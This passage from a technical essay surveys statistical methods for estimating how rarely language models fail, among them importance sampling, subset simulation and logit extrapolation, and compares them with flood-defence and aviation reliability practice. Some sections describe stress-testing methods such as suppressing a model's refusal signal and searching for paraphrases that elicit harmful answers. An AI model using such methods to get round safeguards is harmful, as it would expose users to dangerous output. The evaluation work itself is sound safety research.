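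The forecast missed mainly because the simulated software around the model differed from the real software. Williams and colleagues established this by having GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment, which removes any change in what users ask. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main fault. No one could have calculated the size of that fault from the number of conversations.

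Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. The median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of the variation within a deployment. A confidence interval that assumes a fixed probability does not account for changes from week to week.

For new kinds of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues calculate the lowest rate that their audit could be expected to detect. They assume that it notices any type that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new types. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, each type may appear fewer than ten times with a probability of at most 0.5%:

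P(Binomial(N, θ) < 10) ≤ 0.05/10

With N = 700,000, the smallest such θ is 2.86 × 10^-5, which would produce about 20 cases on average. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a new misbehavior could occur just under 71,500 times a day and still fall below this limit. For measuring known behaviors, OpenAI gives a lower limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is 5,000 times as common as one in a billion.

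Simulating ten times as many conversations would lower both limits only tenfold. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses subset simulation, which reaches rare behaviors through a series of less rare ones.

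## Sampling the tail directly to shorten the extrapolation

A tail fit gives wide intervals because the data stop far short of the target. A developer can instead make the model fail more often than normal, track how much more often, and correct for the difference. The rare event then appears in the data, leaving little or nothing to extrapolate.

The failure rate in deployment depends on two sources of randomness, the prompts users send and the model's answers to them. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways because it usually samples each token (a word or word fragment) at random. If it always picks the most likely token, it gives one answer per prompt, and only the prompts are random. Most of the methods below cover only one of these sources, and what a method estimates depends on which one it covers.

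### Importance sampling

Take one prompt, and let P(y) be the probability that the model answers it with the text y. The developer draws N answers from another distribution Q, called the proposal, under which failures are common. The importance sampling estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ h(y_i) · P(y_i)/Q(y_i)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the answer's weight. A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times likelier counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaged over repeated runs, the estimate is exactly right, provided the proposal can produce every failure that the model can.

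Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. As a share of p², it is

Var(p̂)/p² = (1/N) [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the fraction of answers sampled from the proposal that are failures. χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of failing answers, and it is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor.

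The probability p does not appear on the right-hand side. If half the proposal's answers are failures and χ² is 9, then 1,900 answers give a relative error of 10%, whether p is 10^-4 or 10^-9. Ordinary sampling would need 100 billion answers for the same precision when p is 10^-9.

A proposal this good is hard to find. An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small mismatches compound. If the original model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability 10% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 14,000.

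### A narrow interval can miss most of the failures

The analyst has to estimate the variance from the weights in the sample. If a few rare answers have huge weights, most samples contain none of them, and the interval is much narrower than it should be.

Suppose a model fails with probability 10^-9, by route A in 20% of failures and by route B in the other 80%. The proposal takes route A half the time but route B only once in a million answers. A run of 1,000 answers will typically contain about 500 failures, all by route A and all with the same small weight. The estimate is then 2 × 10^-10, a fifth of the true probability, yet its apparent relative error is only 3% and the 95% interval runs from about 1.9 × 10^-10 to 2.1 × 10^-10.

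About one run in 1,000 contains a route B failure. That failure has two million times the weight of a route A failure, so it raises the estimate to about 800 times the true probability. These rare overestimates make the method right on average, but that is little help to a developer who does only one run. The real standard error is about 25 times the true probability.

The common precaution of taking a tenth of the answers from the original model doesn't help here, because it only prevents weights from exceeding 10. The weight causing the problem is just 0.0008, which is still huge compared with a probability of one in a billion.

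Yang and colleagues point out that estimates of χ² are least reliable where the proposal covers the failures worst. The proposal may therefore miss other failures even when the weights of the observed ones are stable.

### Tests of importance sampling on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early comparison of methods. It covered only random prompts, drawn from eight simple distributions such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments. The model always chose its most likely next token, and the event was that this token matched a particular target. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers.

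The chosen targets had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured on about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. The reference values are rough at the bottom of this range, since 4.3 billion prompts produce a token with probability 10^-9 only about four times.

The importance sampling methods search for prompts that make the target token more likely. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The better version splits each prompt's activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every prompt, which turns 65,536 real prompts into 4.3 billion artificial cases.

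Importance sampling did best, and activation extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling. Activation extrapolation works even without finding a single failing prompt, but it treats the two parts as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that this assumption can bias the method, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

The comparison is less informative about intervals. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other targets. A developer studying a new failure would have no known probabilities for fitting that curve.

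In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues moved to the full answers that ordinary chat models generate at random for a single prompt. To make a proposal distribution, they weakened the internal signal that leads the model to refuse harmful requests. They could also mix the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. An automatic search on 10% of the requests picked the combination expected to give the most stable estimates.

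They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate probabilities near 10^-4 from 500 answers. At that probability, 500 answers from ordinary sampling would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

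Their check does not extend to much lower probabilities. They compared each estimate with the number of failures in 10,000 answers and left out requests with no failures. At a true probability of 10^-4, this would exclude 37% of requests, and a single failure gives a very imprecise reference. The method also produced an estimate of 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, which is too low to check by counting.

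Yang and colleagues went much further into the tail, again with random outputs for one prompt. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original. The training follows a substitute score, such as the probability of a necessary step towards the failure, so it can start without an example of the failure. The score must be high for every important kind of failure, because the trained copy can miss any kind that scores low.

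They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 10^-9, for which they had independent reference probabilities. After training on GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters, 128 answers were enough to estimate events rarer than 10^-7 with an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 16. A fixed-shape fit to 100 exceedances has an error of a factor of 24 in the standard case. This is good evidence that importance sampling can work at one in a billion. But the largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the computation needed to measure the spread over repeated runs limited how large a model they could study.

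### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which approaches a rare event through less rare ones, needs a score for each answer, such as its length or how harmful it is. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the events that the score passes a series of rising levels, ending at the target F_m. Then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_(m−1))

With steps of 0.1, a probability of 10^-9 becomes a product of nine factors, each easy to estimate. For random prompts, the procedure is:

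1. Draw 1,000 prompts and set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach.
2. Start a chain from each of those 100 prompts. Make nine random changes in turn, repeating the previous prompt whenever a change falls below the level or fails a test that keeps prompts in their original proportions.
3. Use the resulting 1,000 prompts to set the next level, and continue until the level reaches the target.

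Nine steps take 8,200 queries, because each step after the first reuses 100 prompts. If the samples were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The nine variances add up to 0.081, which gives a relative error of 28%. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 billion queries to reach the same relative error.

The samples are not independent, because neighboring prompts in a chain resemble one another. For chains of ten, correlation multiplies the variance of a step by

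1 + 2 Σ (j = 1 to 9) (1 − j/10) ρ_j

where ρ_j is the correlation between two prompts j moves apart in whether they pass the next level. If neighbors have a correlation of 0.5 and it halves with each further move, the variance is 2.6 times as large. If neighbors have a correlation of 0.8 and it shrinks by a fifth with each further move, the variance is 5.4 times as large. The first step escapes this because its prompts are independent.

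The table compares these errors with those of tail fits to 100 exceedances in the standard case. The last column shows how the standard error changes when the number of orders of magnitude to cover doubles and the sample size per fit or per step stays the same.

| Method | SE of ln p̂ | 95% interval, factor each way | Growth of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation, independent samples | 0.28 | 1.7 | 1.4 times |
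| Subset simulation, correlation 0.5 | 0.44 | 2.4 | about 1.4 times |
| Subset simulation, correlation 0.8 | 0.63 | 3.5 | about 1.4 times |
| Fixed-shape tail fit | 1.6 | 24 | 2 times |
| Free-shape tail fit, γ = 0 | 13 | no useful interval | 4 times |

The error of subset simulation grows slowly because each step adds an independent error, and these errors partly cancel. In a tail fit, a single error in the slope or curvature affects the whole extrapolated distance. The comparison slightly favors subset simulation, since doubling the number of steps also takes about twice as many queries. With a fixed total budget, doubling the steps would double its error too, but the error would start much lower, and the method would not assume anything about the tail's shape.

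The correlated figures may still be too small, because they treat the chains and the steps as independent although many chains can descend from the same early prompt. If the errors of all nine steps were perfectly correlated, the relative error would be 85% even with independent samples within each step. The method can also miss a whole region of failures if the low-scoring prompts that lead to it drop out at an early level.

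The estimate and its spread depend heavily on the score used to measure progress towards the event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) studies a related method for random outputs, which copies partial answers that seem to be moving towards the event and adjusts their weights. For one prompt, direct sampling estimated the event's probability as 9.06 × 10^-5. The method's estimates ranged from 5.0 × 10^-5 to 1.24 × 10^-4, depending on which internal layer measured progress and on another setting, and the reported spreads ranged from about 10^-5 to 2.6 × 10^-4. A competing method gave 1.54 × 10^-4 with a spread of 5.23 × 10^-4, more than three times the estimate.

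### RARETRAP and its constructed prompts

In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues used a system called RARETRAP to apply subset simulation to twelve models. They needed prompts that they could change slightly and whose probabilities they knew, so RARETRAP builds each prompt from 200 random numbers. It uses the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate, to turn these numbers into 40 tokens. The prompt is usually a meaningless string of characters from several scripts.

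They measured how often such prompts led a model to write at least 20,000 tokens or to repeat itself almost endlessly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.35 × 10^-4. This estimate took 3,700 queries, and its relative error would be about 17% if the samples had been independent. GPT-5.4, at a very high effort setting, reached the same length with a probability of about 1.3%.

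These probabilities apply to the constructed prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that they do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. Changing the surrogate raised Qwen3-14B's estimated probability of repetition from 4.1 × 10^-4 to 6.1 × 10^-3, and some other estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. A confidence interval for one surrogate would not account for such a change, because each surrogate defines a different probability. The prompts were also so unusual that a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

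The open-weight models always chose the most likely token, so their estimates reflect randomness only in the prompts. The estimates for the two commercial models, which sampled their answers, also reflect randomness in the outputs.

Eshra and colleagues checked four cases against direct sampling, and in each case the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the direct-sampling interval. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of those checks. Their smallest reported estimate, 2.33 × 10^-4, took four levels, so RARETRAP has not yet been shown to work over the nine levels needed to reach one in a billion.

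The procedure can stall. In one of their sensitivity tests, on Qwen3-14B, two successive levels had the same answer length, 275 tokens, and the table gives no probability after 5,500 queries. When many prompts have the same score, the fraction that passes a level may not be one tenth. Eshra and colleagues note that such ties can bias the estimate and that their program doesn't correct for them.

### Bootstrapping whole chains

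In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) give intervals for a method that combines chains with importance weights. The method covers random outputs for one prompt. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories would continue a story about a rhinoceros in text that is very hard to read.

Each chain starts with one continuation. At every step, the program cuts the text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result, favoring harder text. This preference grows stronger as the chain proceeds. The program then combines the chains with 200,000 ordinary continuations and reweights them to recover the original probabilities.

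To get the intervals, they resampled whole chains with replacement 100 times, recalculated everything each time, and took percentiles that leave out 2% to 3% at each end. Resampling whole chains rather than single texts preserves the correlation within each chain. In the tails, the resulting 96% intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from a similar amount of direct sampling.

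The intervals assume that each chain has run long enough for its starting point to stop affecting its samples. To check this, Dorman and colleagues compared their estimates with those from the first half of each chain. The estimates differed by about half the interval's width or slightly less. This suggests that the interval omits a bias as large as the error it measures. Longer chains would reduce both the bias and the interval's width, while more chains would only narrow the interval.

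Chains can also fail to find separate regions of failures. Yang and colleagues applied this approach to their own test events and found no examples of the events with probabilities below about 10^-5. If all the chains miss the same region, bootstrapping them cannot reveal the omission.

### Guaranteed lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues again consider random outputs for one prompt, but avoid sampling error for the lower end of the interval. All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. Their program searches the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Since these are only some of the harmful answers, the total can't exceed the true probability.

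This guarantee depends on a classifier that labels answers correctly. It also requires that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so that the program can count a whole branch at once. An answer that gives dangerous instructions and then retracts them would still count as harmful.

In one test, Phi-4 received a question about the ingredients of an explosive. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 2.27 × 10^-14. The upper bound still came from ordinary sampling and the Clopper-Pearson formula. It was 13 orders of magnitude higher, at 0.264, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about twelve complete answers.

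Such a search can prove a model unsafe by showing that its failure probability is above some limit, but it cannot prove the model safe. Proving with equal certainty that the failure probability is at most 10^-9 would require finding harmless answers that together make up all but a billionth of the total probability. This is infeasible for answers of ordinary length, because each position has tens of thousands of possible tokens.

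### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Logit path extrapolation also makes failures common, but it goes back to fitting a line. It needs a variant of the model with less safety training, or with its tendency to refuse removed. At every token, the developer mixes the two models' logits, the scores that each model turns into token probabilities:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe variant

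The model is the less safe variant at α = 0, where it fails often, and the original model at α = 1. Failures become rarer as α rises, and once their probability is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly. The developer measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are still common, then extends the line to α = 1. The method covers random outputs for one prompt.

Researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused in 100 attempts. The method separated requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. It matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and did better than importance sampling from the less safe variant. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, which is easier than giving each one an accurate probability and interval.

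Sampling error is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose two mixtures fail at rates of 50% and 5%, each measured on 100 answers, and the line through these points reaches 10^-9 at the original model. The standard error of ln p̂ is then about 3.9, so the 95% interval extends a factor of about 2,000 each way. With 10,000 answers per point, the interval narrows to a factor of about two each way. The remaining risk is that the line bends between 5% and 10^-9, where the developer has no measurements. More answers at the same two points would not reveal the bend.

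The two models may also fail in different ways. If the original has a rare failure that the less safe variant almost never commits, the mixtures may show only the variant's usual failures, and the line will reflect only those.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An accurate probability for one prompt is a poor guide to the probabilities for others, even close paraphrases. The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues used for their forecasts were not attempts to trick the model. Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers to one request was 5 × 10^-12, but the rate for the most dangerous paraphrase was 1.5 × 10^-3, which is 300 million times as high. A developer who studied only the original wording would greatly underestimate the risk.

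Better estimates for individual prompts would make the scores in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues less noisy, but the developer would still have to extrapolate from a few thousand prompts to a billion.

Importance sampling could in principle cover prompts and outputs together. The developer would draw both from altered distributions and multiply two weights:

weight = [probability of the prompt / altered probability of the prompt] × [P(y)/Q(y)]

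The first ratio requires the probability that a user sends each exact prompt, which nobody knows for real traffic. Wu and Hilton suggest using another generative model to define the distribution of prompts, and Angell and colleagues propose simulated users for longer conversations. The probabilities would then be available, but they would describe the simulator rather than real users. If real users send a certain attack ten times as often as the simulator does, the estimate will understate that attack's contribution by a factor of ten, and sampling more simulated conversations will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

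## How narrow an interval must be to support a decision

An interval supports a decision when every value in it calls for the same action. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure probability is below some tolerance. The developer can release the model if the interval's upper limit is below the tolerance, and should hold it back if the lower limit is above the tolerance. If the tolerance lies between the limits, the data are compatible with either action. An interval spanning nine orders of magnitude can therefore be narrow enough if it lies entirely on one side of the tolerance, while even a factor of two is too wide if the tolerance falls inside the interval.

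### From a tolerance to a safety margin

A tolerance of one expected failure per billion queries is a failure probability of 10^-9 per query. A stricter rule, a 95% chance of no failures in a billion queries, requires about 5 × 10^-11, and one expected failure a year at 2.5 billion messages a day requires about 10^-12. As de Valk notes, legislators and regulators often set the maximum failure rate of structures such as flood defenses. They choose it on social and economic grounds, whether or not anyone can estimate probabilities that small.

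In the standard case with 100 exceedances and a fixed shape, the 95% profile interval runs from 0.03 to 19 expected failures per billion queries. If the developer tolerates 1,000 failures per billion, the model passes, since even the upper limit is about 50 times lower. If the developer tolerates only one, the interval is too wide to decide whether the model passes, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 times below the tolerance to 19 times the tolerance. A one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 12, which is still too high.

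The safety margin is how far the estimate must lie below the tolerance for the upper limit to be below it too. For an estimate of 10^-9, the upper profile limits give these margins in orders of magnitude:

| Exceedances | Tests | Upper limit, fixed shape | Margin | Upper limit, free shape | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^-6 | 3.5 | 6 × 10^-4 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^-8 | 1.3 | 9 × 10^-6 | 4.0 |
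| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^-9 | 0.4 | 1 × 10^-7 | 2.1 |

The free-shape limits are for a typical sample from an exponential tail. All the margins grow if the tolerance itself is 10^-9, because the estimate must be lower and the extrapolation longer. With a fixed shape, the estimate would have to be about 10^-16 with ten exceedances and 3 × 10^-11 with a hundred. With a free shape and a hundred exceedances, the level would have to be nearly 190 scale units above the threshold instead of 16.

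The fixed-shape margins assume that the shape is correct. If the true γ were 0.1, the event would be 680 times as likely, so the margin would need another 2.8 orders of magnitude. With 100 exceedances, the total margin would then be 4.1 orders of magnitude, about the same as the free-shape margin. Fixing the shape therefore barely reduces the margin if the developer also allows for a modest error in the shape.

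Past forecast errors can also help set the margin. In tests by Jones and colleagues, 28% of worst-query forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten, so a margin of one order of magnitude would have failed at most 28% of the time. Those forecasts extended to at most 90,000 queries.

### Choosing by expected loss

A developer who must act now can choose the action with the lowest expected loss, even if the interval contains the tolerated failure probability. When harm is proportional to the number of failures, the predictive probability of failure is enough for this calculation.

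Suppose, with invented figures, that each failure does $10,000 of harm and that a filter would stop every failure at a cost of $1 million per billion queries. The filter is worth buying if the predictive probability is above 10^-7. The earlier predictive probabilities then lead to these choices:

| Fit | Expected failures per billion | Expected harm | Buy the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, 100 exceedances | 3.2 | $32,000 | No |
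| Fixed shape, 10 exceedances | 680 | $6.8 million | Yes |
| Free shape, 100 exceedances | 600 to 2,000 | $6 million to $20 million | Yes |

Each row gives a clear answer despite its wide interval. The first two rows have the same best estimate, 10^-9, and differ only in how much data supports it. The range in the last row covers three priors for the shape, and the developer should buy the filter under all three. But the first and last rows use the same amount of data and lead to opposite choices, so the developer still has to decide whether to trust the exponential tail. Expected loss isn't enough to decide by if one failure could be catastrophic, or if a thousand failures would do much more than a thousand times the harm of one.

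### When to buy more tests

More tests are worth buying only if some result would change the action. In the fixed-shape example with ten exceedances, the developer buys the filter, but there is an 82% posterior probability that the true rate is below 10^-7, in which case the filter is a waste of money. Knowing the true rate would save about $740,000 per billion queries on average. This is the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most the developer should pay for tests.

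If the tolerance is fixed, the number of tests needed depends on how close the true rate is to it. Suppose the tolerance is 10^-9 and the shape is known to be zero. If the true rate is a tenth of the tolerance, a typical sample needs about 220 exceedances, or 22,000 tests, to bring the upper limit below the tolerance. If the true rate is half the tolerance, it needs about 220,000 tests. If the shape must be estimated too, even the first case takes more than a million tests. If the true rate equals the tolerance, no amount of testing is likely to show which of the two actions is better, though they may then be about equally good.

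### Sea defenses for a one-in-10,000-year flood

Dutch engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1930s. They used to build dykes according to the highest flood on record. In 1939 P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted how often high tides at Hoek van Holland had exceeded each level over 50 years, and found a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Such a line corresponds to a tail with its shape fixed at γ = 0. On February 1, 1953, before the country had strengthened its dykes, a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people.

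The government then appointed the Delta Committee to plan new defenses, with the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam among its advisers. *Mathematical Problems Raised by the Flood Disaster 1953* (van Dantzig, 1954) separates the statistical problem of extrapolating sea levels from the economic problem of choosing a height. It describes the tail's scale by a "halving height", the rise in level that makes a flood half as frequent. This was 18 cm for all high tides, but about 23 cm for winter tides during dangerous types of storm, with a 99% upper confidence limit of 28.9 cm. Making a flood 10,000 times rarer takes 13.3 halvings, which is 2.4 m of height at 18 cm per halving, 3.1 m at 23 cm and 3.8 m at the upper limit. Including ordinary tides had made the tail look lighter than it was, and including ordinary prompts can hide the tail of a rare attack in the same way.

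The selected data fitted an exponential tail very well, but van Dantzig warned that even a perfect fit does not guarantee the extrapolation. If someone throws a die with worn edges n times and it never comes to rest on an edge, the recorded results give no sign that it could. One can say only, with confidence 1 − α, that the probability of this unseen event is at most about (1/n) ln(1/α). For α = 0.05 this bound is the rule of three, which van Dantzig gave nearly thirty years before the paper usually credited with it. He recommended using the exponential tail for the time being, while physicists worked out what kinds of storm surge were possible. In an earlier lecture, *De verantwoordelijkheden van de statisticus* (1953), he had argued that statisticians must compromise between their mathematical and social consciences, because the mathematical one alone would hardly ever let them apply their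 theory.

The economic problem is easier than the statistical one because a dyke can have any height. In a simplified version, suppose each metre costs c, all future floods would cost V times their annual probability, and raising the dyke by h metres lowers that probability from p₀ to p₀e^(−αh). The total cost is

ch + V p₀ e^(−αh)

which is lowest when the remaining flood probability is c/(αV). Here α is the rate of decline per metre, about 3 for a halving height of 23 cm. If the estimate of V or p₀ is wrong by a factor of ten, the best height changes by (ln 10)/α, or only 0.76 m. A large relative error in the probability can therefore have a fairly modest effect on the design, as long as α is right.

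The Delta Committee's analysis put the optimal annual probability of flooding all of central Holland at 8 × 10^-6, according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The committee considered this analysis very uncertain and advised a standard of 10^-4. The flood records gave an annual probability of 10^-4 for a sea level of 5 m at Hoek van Holland, where the sea reached 3.85 m in 1953. The two probabilities are not directly comparable, since water above the design level need not flood the whole region. If each extra 23 cm of height halves the probability, the difference between them corresponds to about 0.8 m.

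Later estimates showed how uncertain the 10,000-year level was. In *Improving 10⁴-year surge level estimates*, van den Brink, Können and colleagues (2004) fitted a free-shape model to 117 annual maxima of the surge, the height of the water above the predicted tide. They estimated the 10,000-year surge at 3.78 m, with a 95% interval from 2.92 to 6.44 m, and knew of no physical process that would keep a surge below the upper limit. In *The reliability of extreme surge levels*, van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh divided a long climate simulation into 46 records of 116 years. For Delfzijl, further north, the estimates of the 10,000-year surge ranged from 4.5 to 17 m, although every record came from the same simulated climate. Both studies extrapolated to only about a hundred times the length of the record.

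Baart, Bakker and colleagues (2011) argue in *Using 18th century storm-surge data from the Dutch Coast* that designing for the upper limit would probably be needlessly expensive. They also reject using the best estimate alone, because engineers would then not see the uncertainty. To get more data, they reconstructed three large 18th-century storms from paintings, written records and shell deposits. For a flood in 1717, they used the church in paintings of a coastal village as a reference point to work out how much of the dunes the sea had removed.

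Van den Brink, Können and colleagues got much more data by treating archived seasonal forecasts as 1,569 extra years of weather. The estimate rose slightly to 3.96 m, and the width of the interval shrank from 3.52 m to 0.84 m. But de Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, warn that systematic errors in a weather model can easily outweigh the gain in precision. To address this, they estimate the location and scale from real measurements and take only the shape from the simulations. The Dutch meteorological institute (KNMI, 2023) had already identified the shape as the main source of error in return values. Better estimates are now needed more than before because updated Dutch safety standards call for return periods of up to ten million years.

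A language model developer could use this approach by estimating the shape from a large set of generated queries and the scale from a smaller set of real ones. This would work only if both kinds of query had the same tail shape, and forecast errors have so far differed between natural and generated prompts.

### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Aviation rules require civil aircraft systems to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this limit is not absurdly strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

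Testing cannot establish such a rate in a reasonable time. If an engineer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance of surviving another t hours as

t₀/(t₀ + t)

An engineer needs a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of another billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

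Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating with reliability growth models, which predict how a program's failure rate will fall as programmers find and fix its bugs. In one experiment the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six bugs, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The ten-hour target required 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, eleven orders of magnitude lower. Even if the line stayed straight, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, so nobody could follow or check the extrapolated schedule.

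Another option is to run several independently written programs and take the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli add that tests may not reveal these excess joint failures in very reliable systems. If joint failures occur at a rate of 10^-7 per hour when independence predicts 10^-10, there is about a 92% chance that none will occur in a century of testing.

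They conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment, and find neither option appealing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic and argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Language models are easier to test at scale than flight control systems. Testing flight control for a billion hours is infeasible, but three billion queries are only slightly more than ChatGPT received in a day in mid-2025. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $3 million. If the stakes were high enough, a developer could run that many queries instead of extrapolating.

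The difficulty would then be in grading the answers. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but engineers must now worry about the test setup and the method of judging results. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, three billion queries produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If it misses half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. The queries must also resemble real use.

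### Combining tests with other evidence

One reply to these limits is that engineers know more about a system than its test results. They know how they designed it and how similar systems performed, and they may have proved some of its properties. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence should count, but calculate that it usually adds little. Suppose a development method has produced n systems that all met their target. Starting from ignorance about the method, the probability that the next one will also succeed is

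(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Even if ten out of ten earlier systems succeeded, there is still an 8% chance that the next one will fall short. Using that record as the starting point for a long test gives more confidence than the test alone, but not the several orders of magnitude that are missing. An engineer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing has to believe in roughly that figure before the test begins.

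In 2011 they put more emphasis on a different kind of evidence, which supports the claim that a system has no faults at all. The probability of a failure is then

P(failure) = P(system is imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Suppose 10,000 tests without a failure limit the second factor to 3 × 10^-4. Reaching 10^-9 would then require a first factor of about 3 × 10^-6, or near certainty that the system is perfect. Such certainty might be conceivable for a very simple program. But a language model that samples its answers gives almost every possible answer some probability, so any claim of perfection would have to be about a safeguard outside the model.

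The aviation certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discuss sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. It relies instead on good development practice, which both authors consider insufficient. The general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the same standard also states how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s prohibited assuming a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software, so designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection.

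What an engineer can credibly claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea of a universal limit on such claims.

Separate protection could also reduce what a language model developer has to prove. If a filter checks the model's answers, the probability that a harmful answer reaches a user is

P(model fails) × P(filter misses it, if the model fails)

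With 100 exceedances and a fixed shape, the upper limit for the first factor is 1.9 × 10^-8, so the filter has to miss fewer than one failure in 19 to meet a tolerance of 10^-9. By the rule of three, the developer could establish this by testing the filter on about 60 harmful answers, if it catches all of them. With a free shape, the upper limit is 9 × 10^-6, and the developer would need about 27,000 harmful answers.

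Testing the filter on harmful answers the model actually gave avoids assuming that the model and the filter fail independently. But those answers must be a fair sample of the ones that would occur in deployment, and rare failures are hard to collect. If the developer collects them by making the model fail more often, the filter may face easier cases than it would in deployment.
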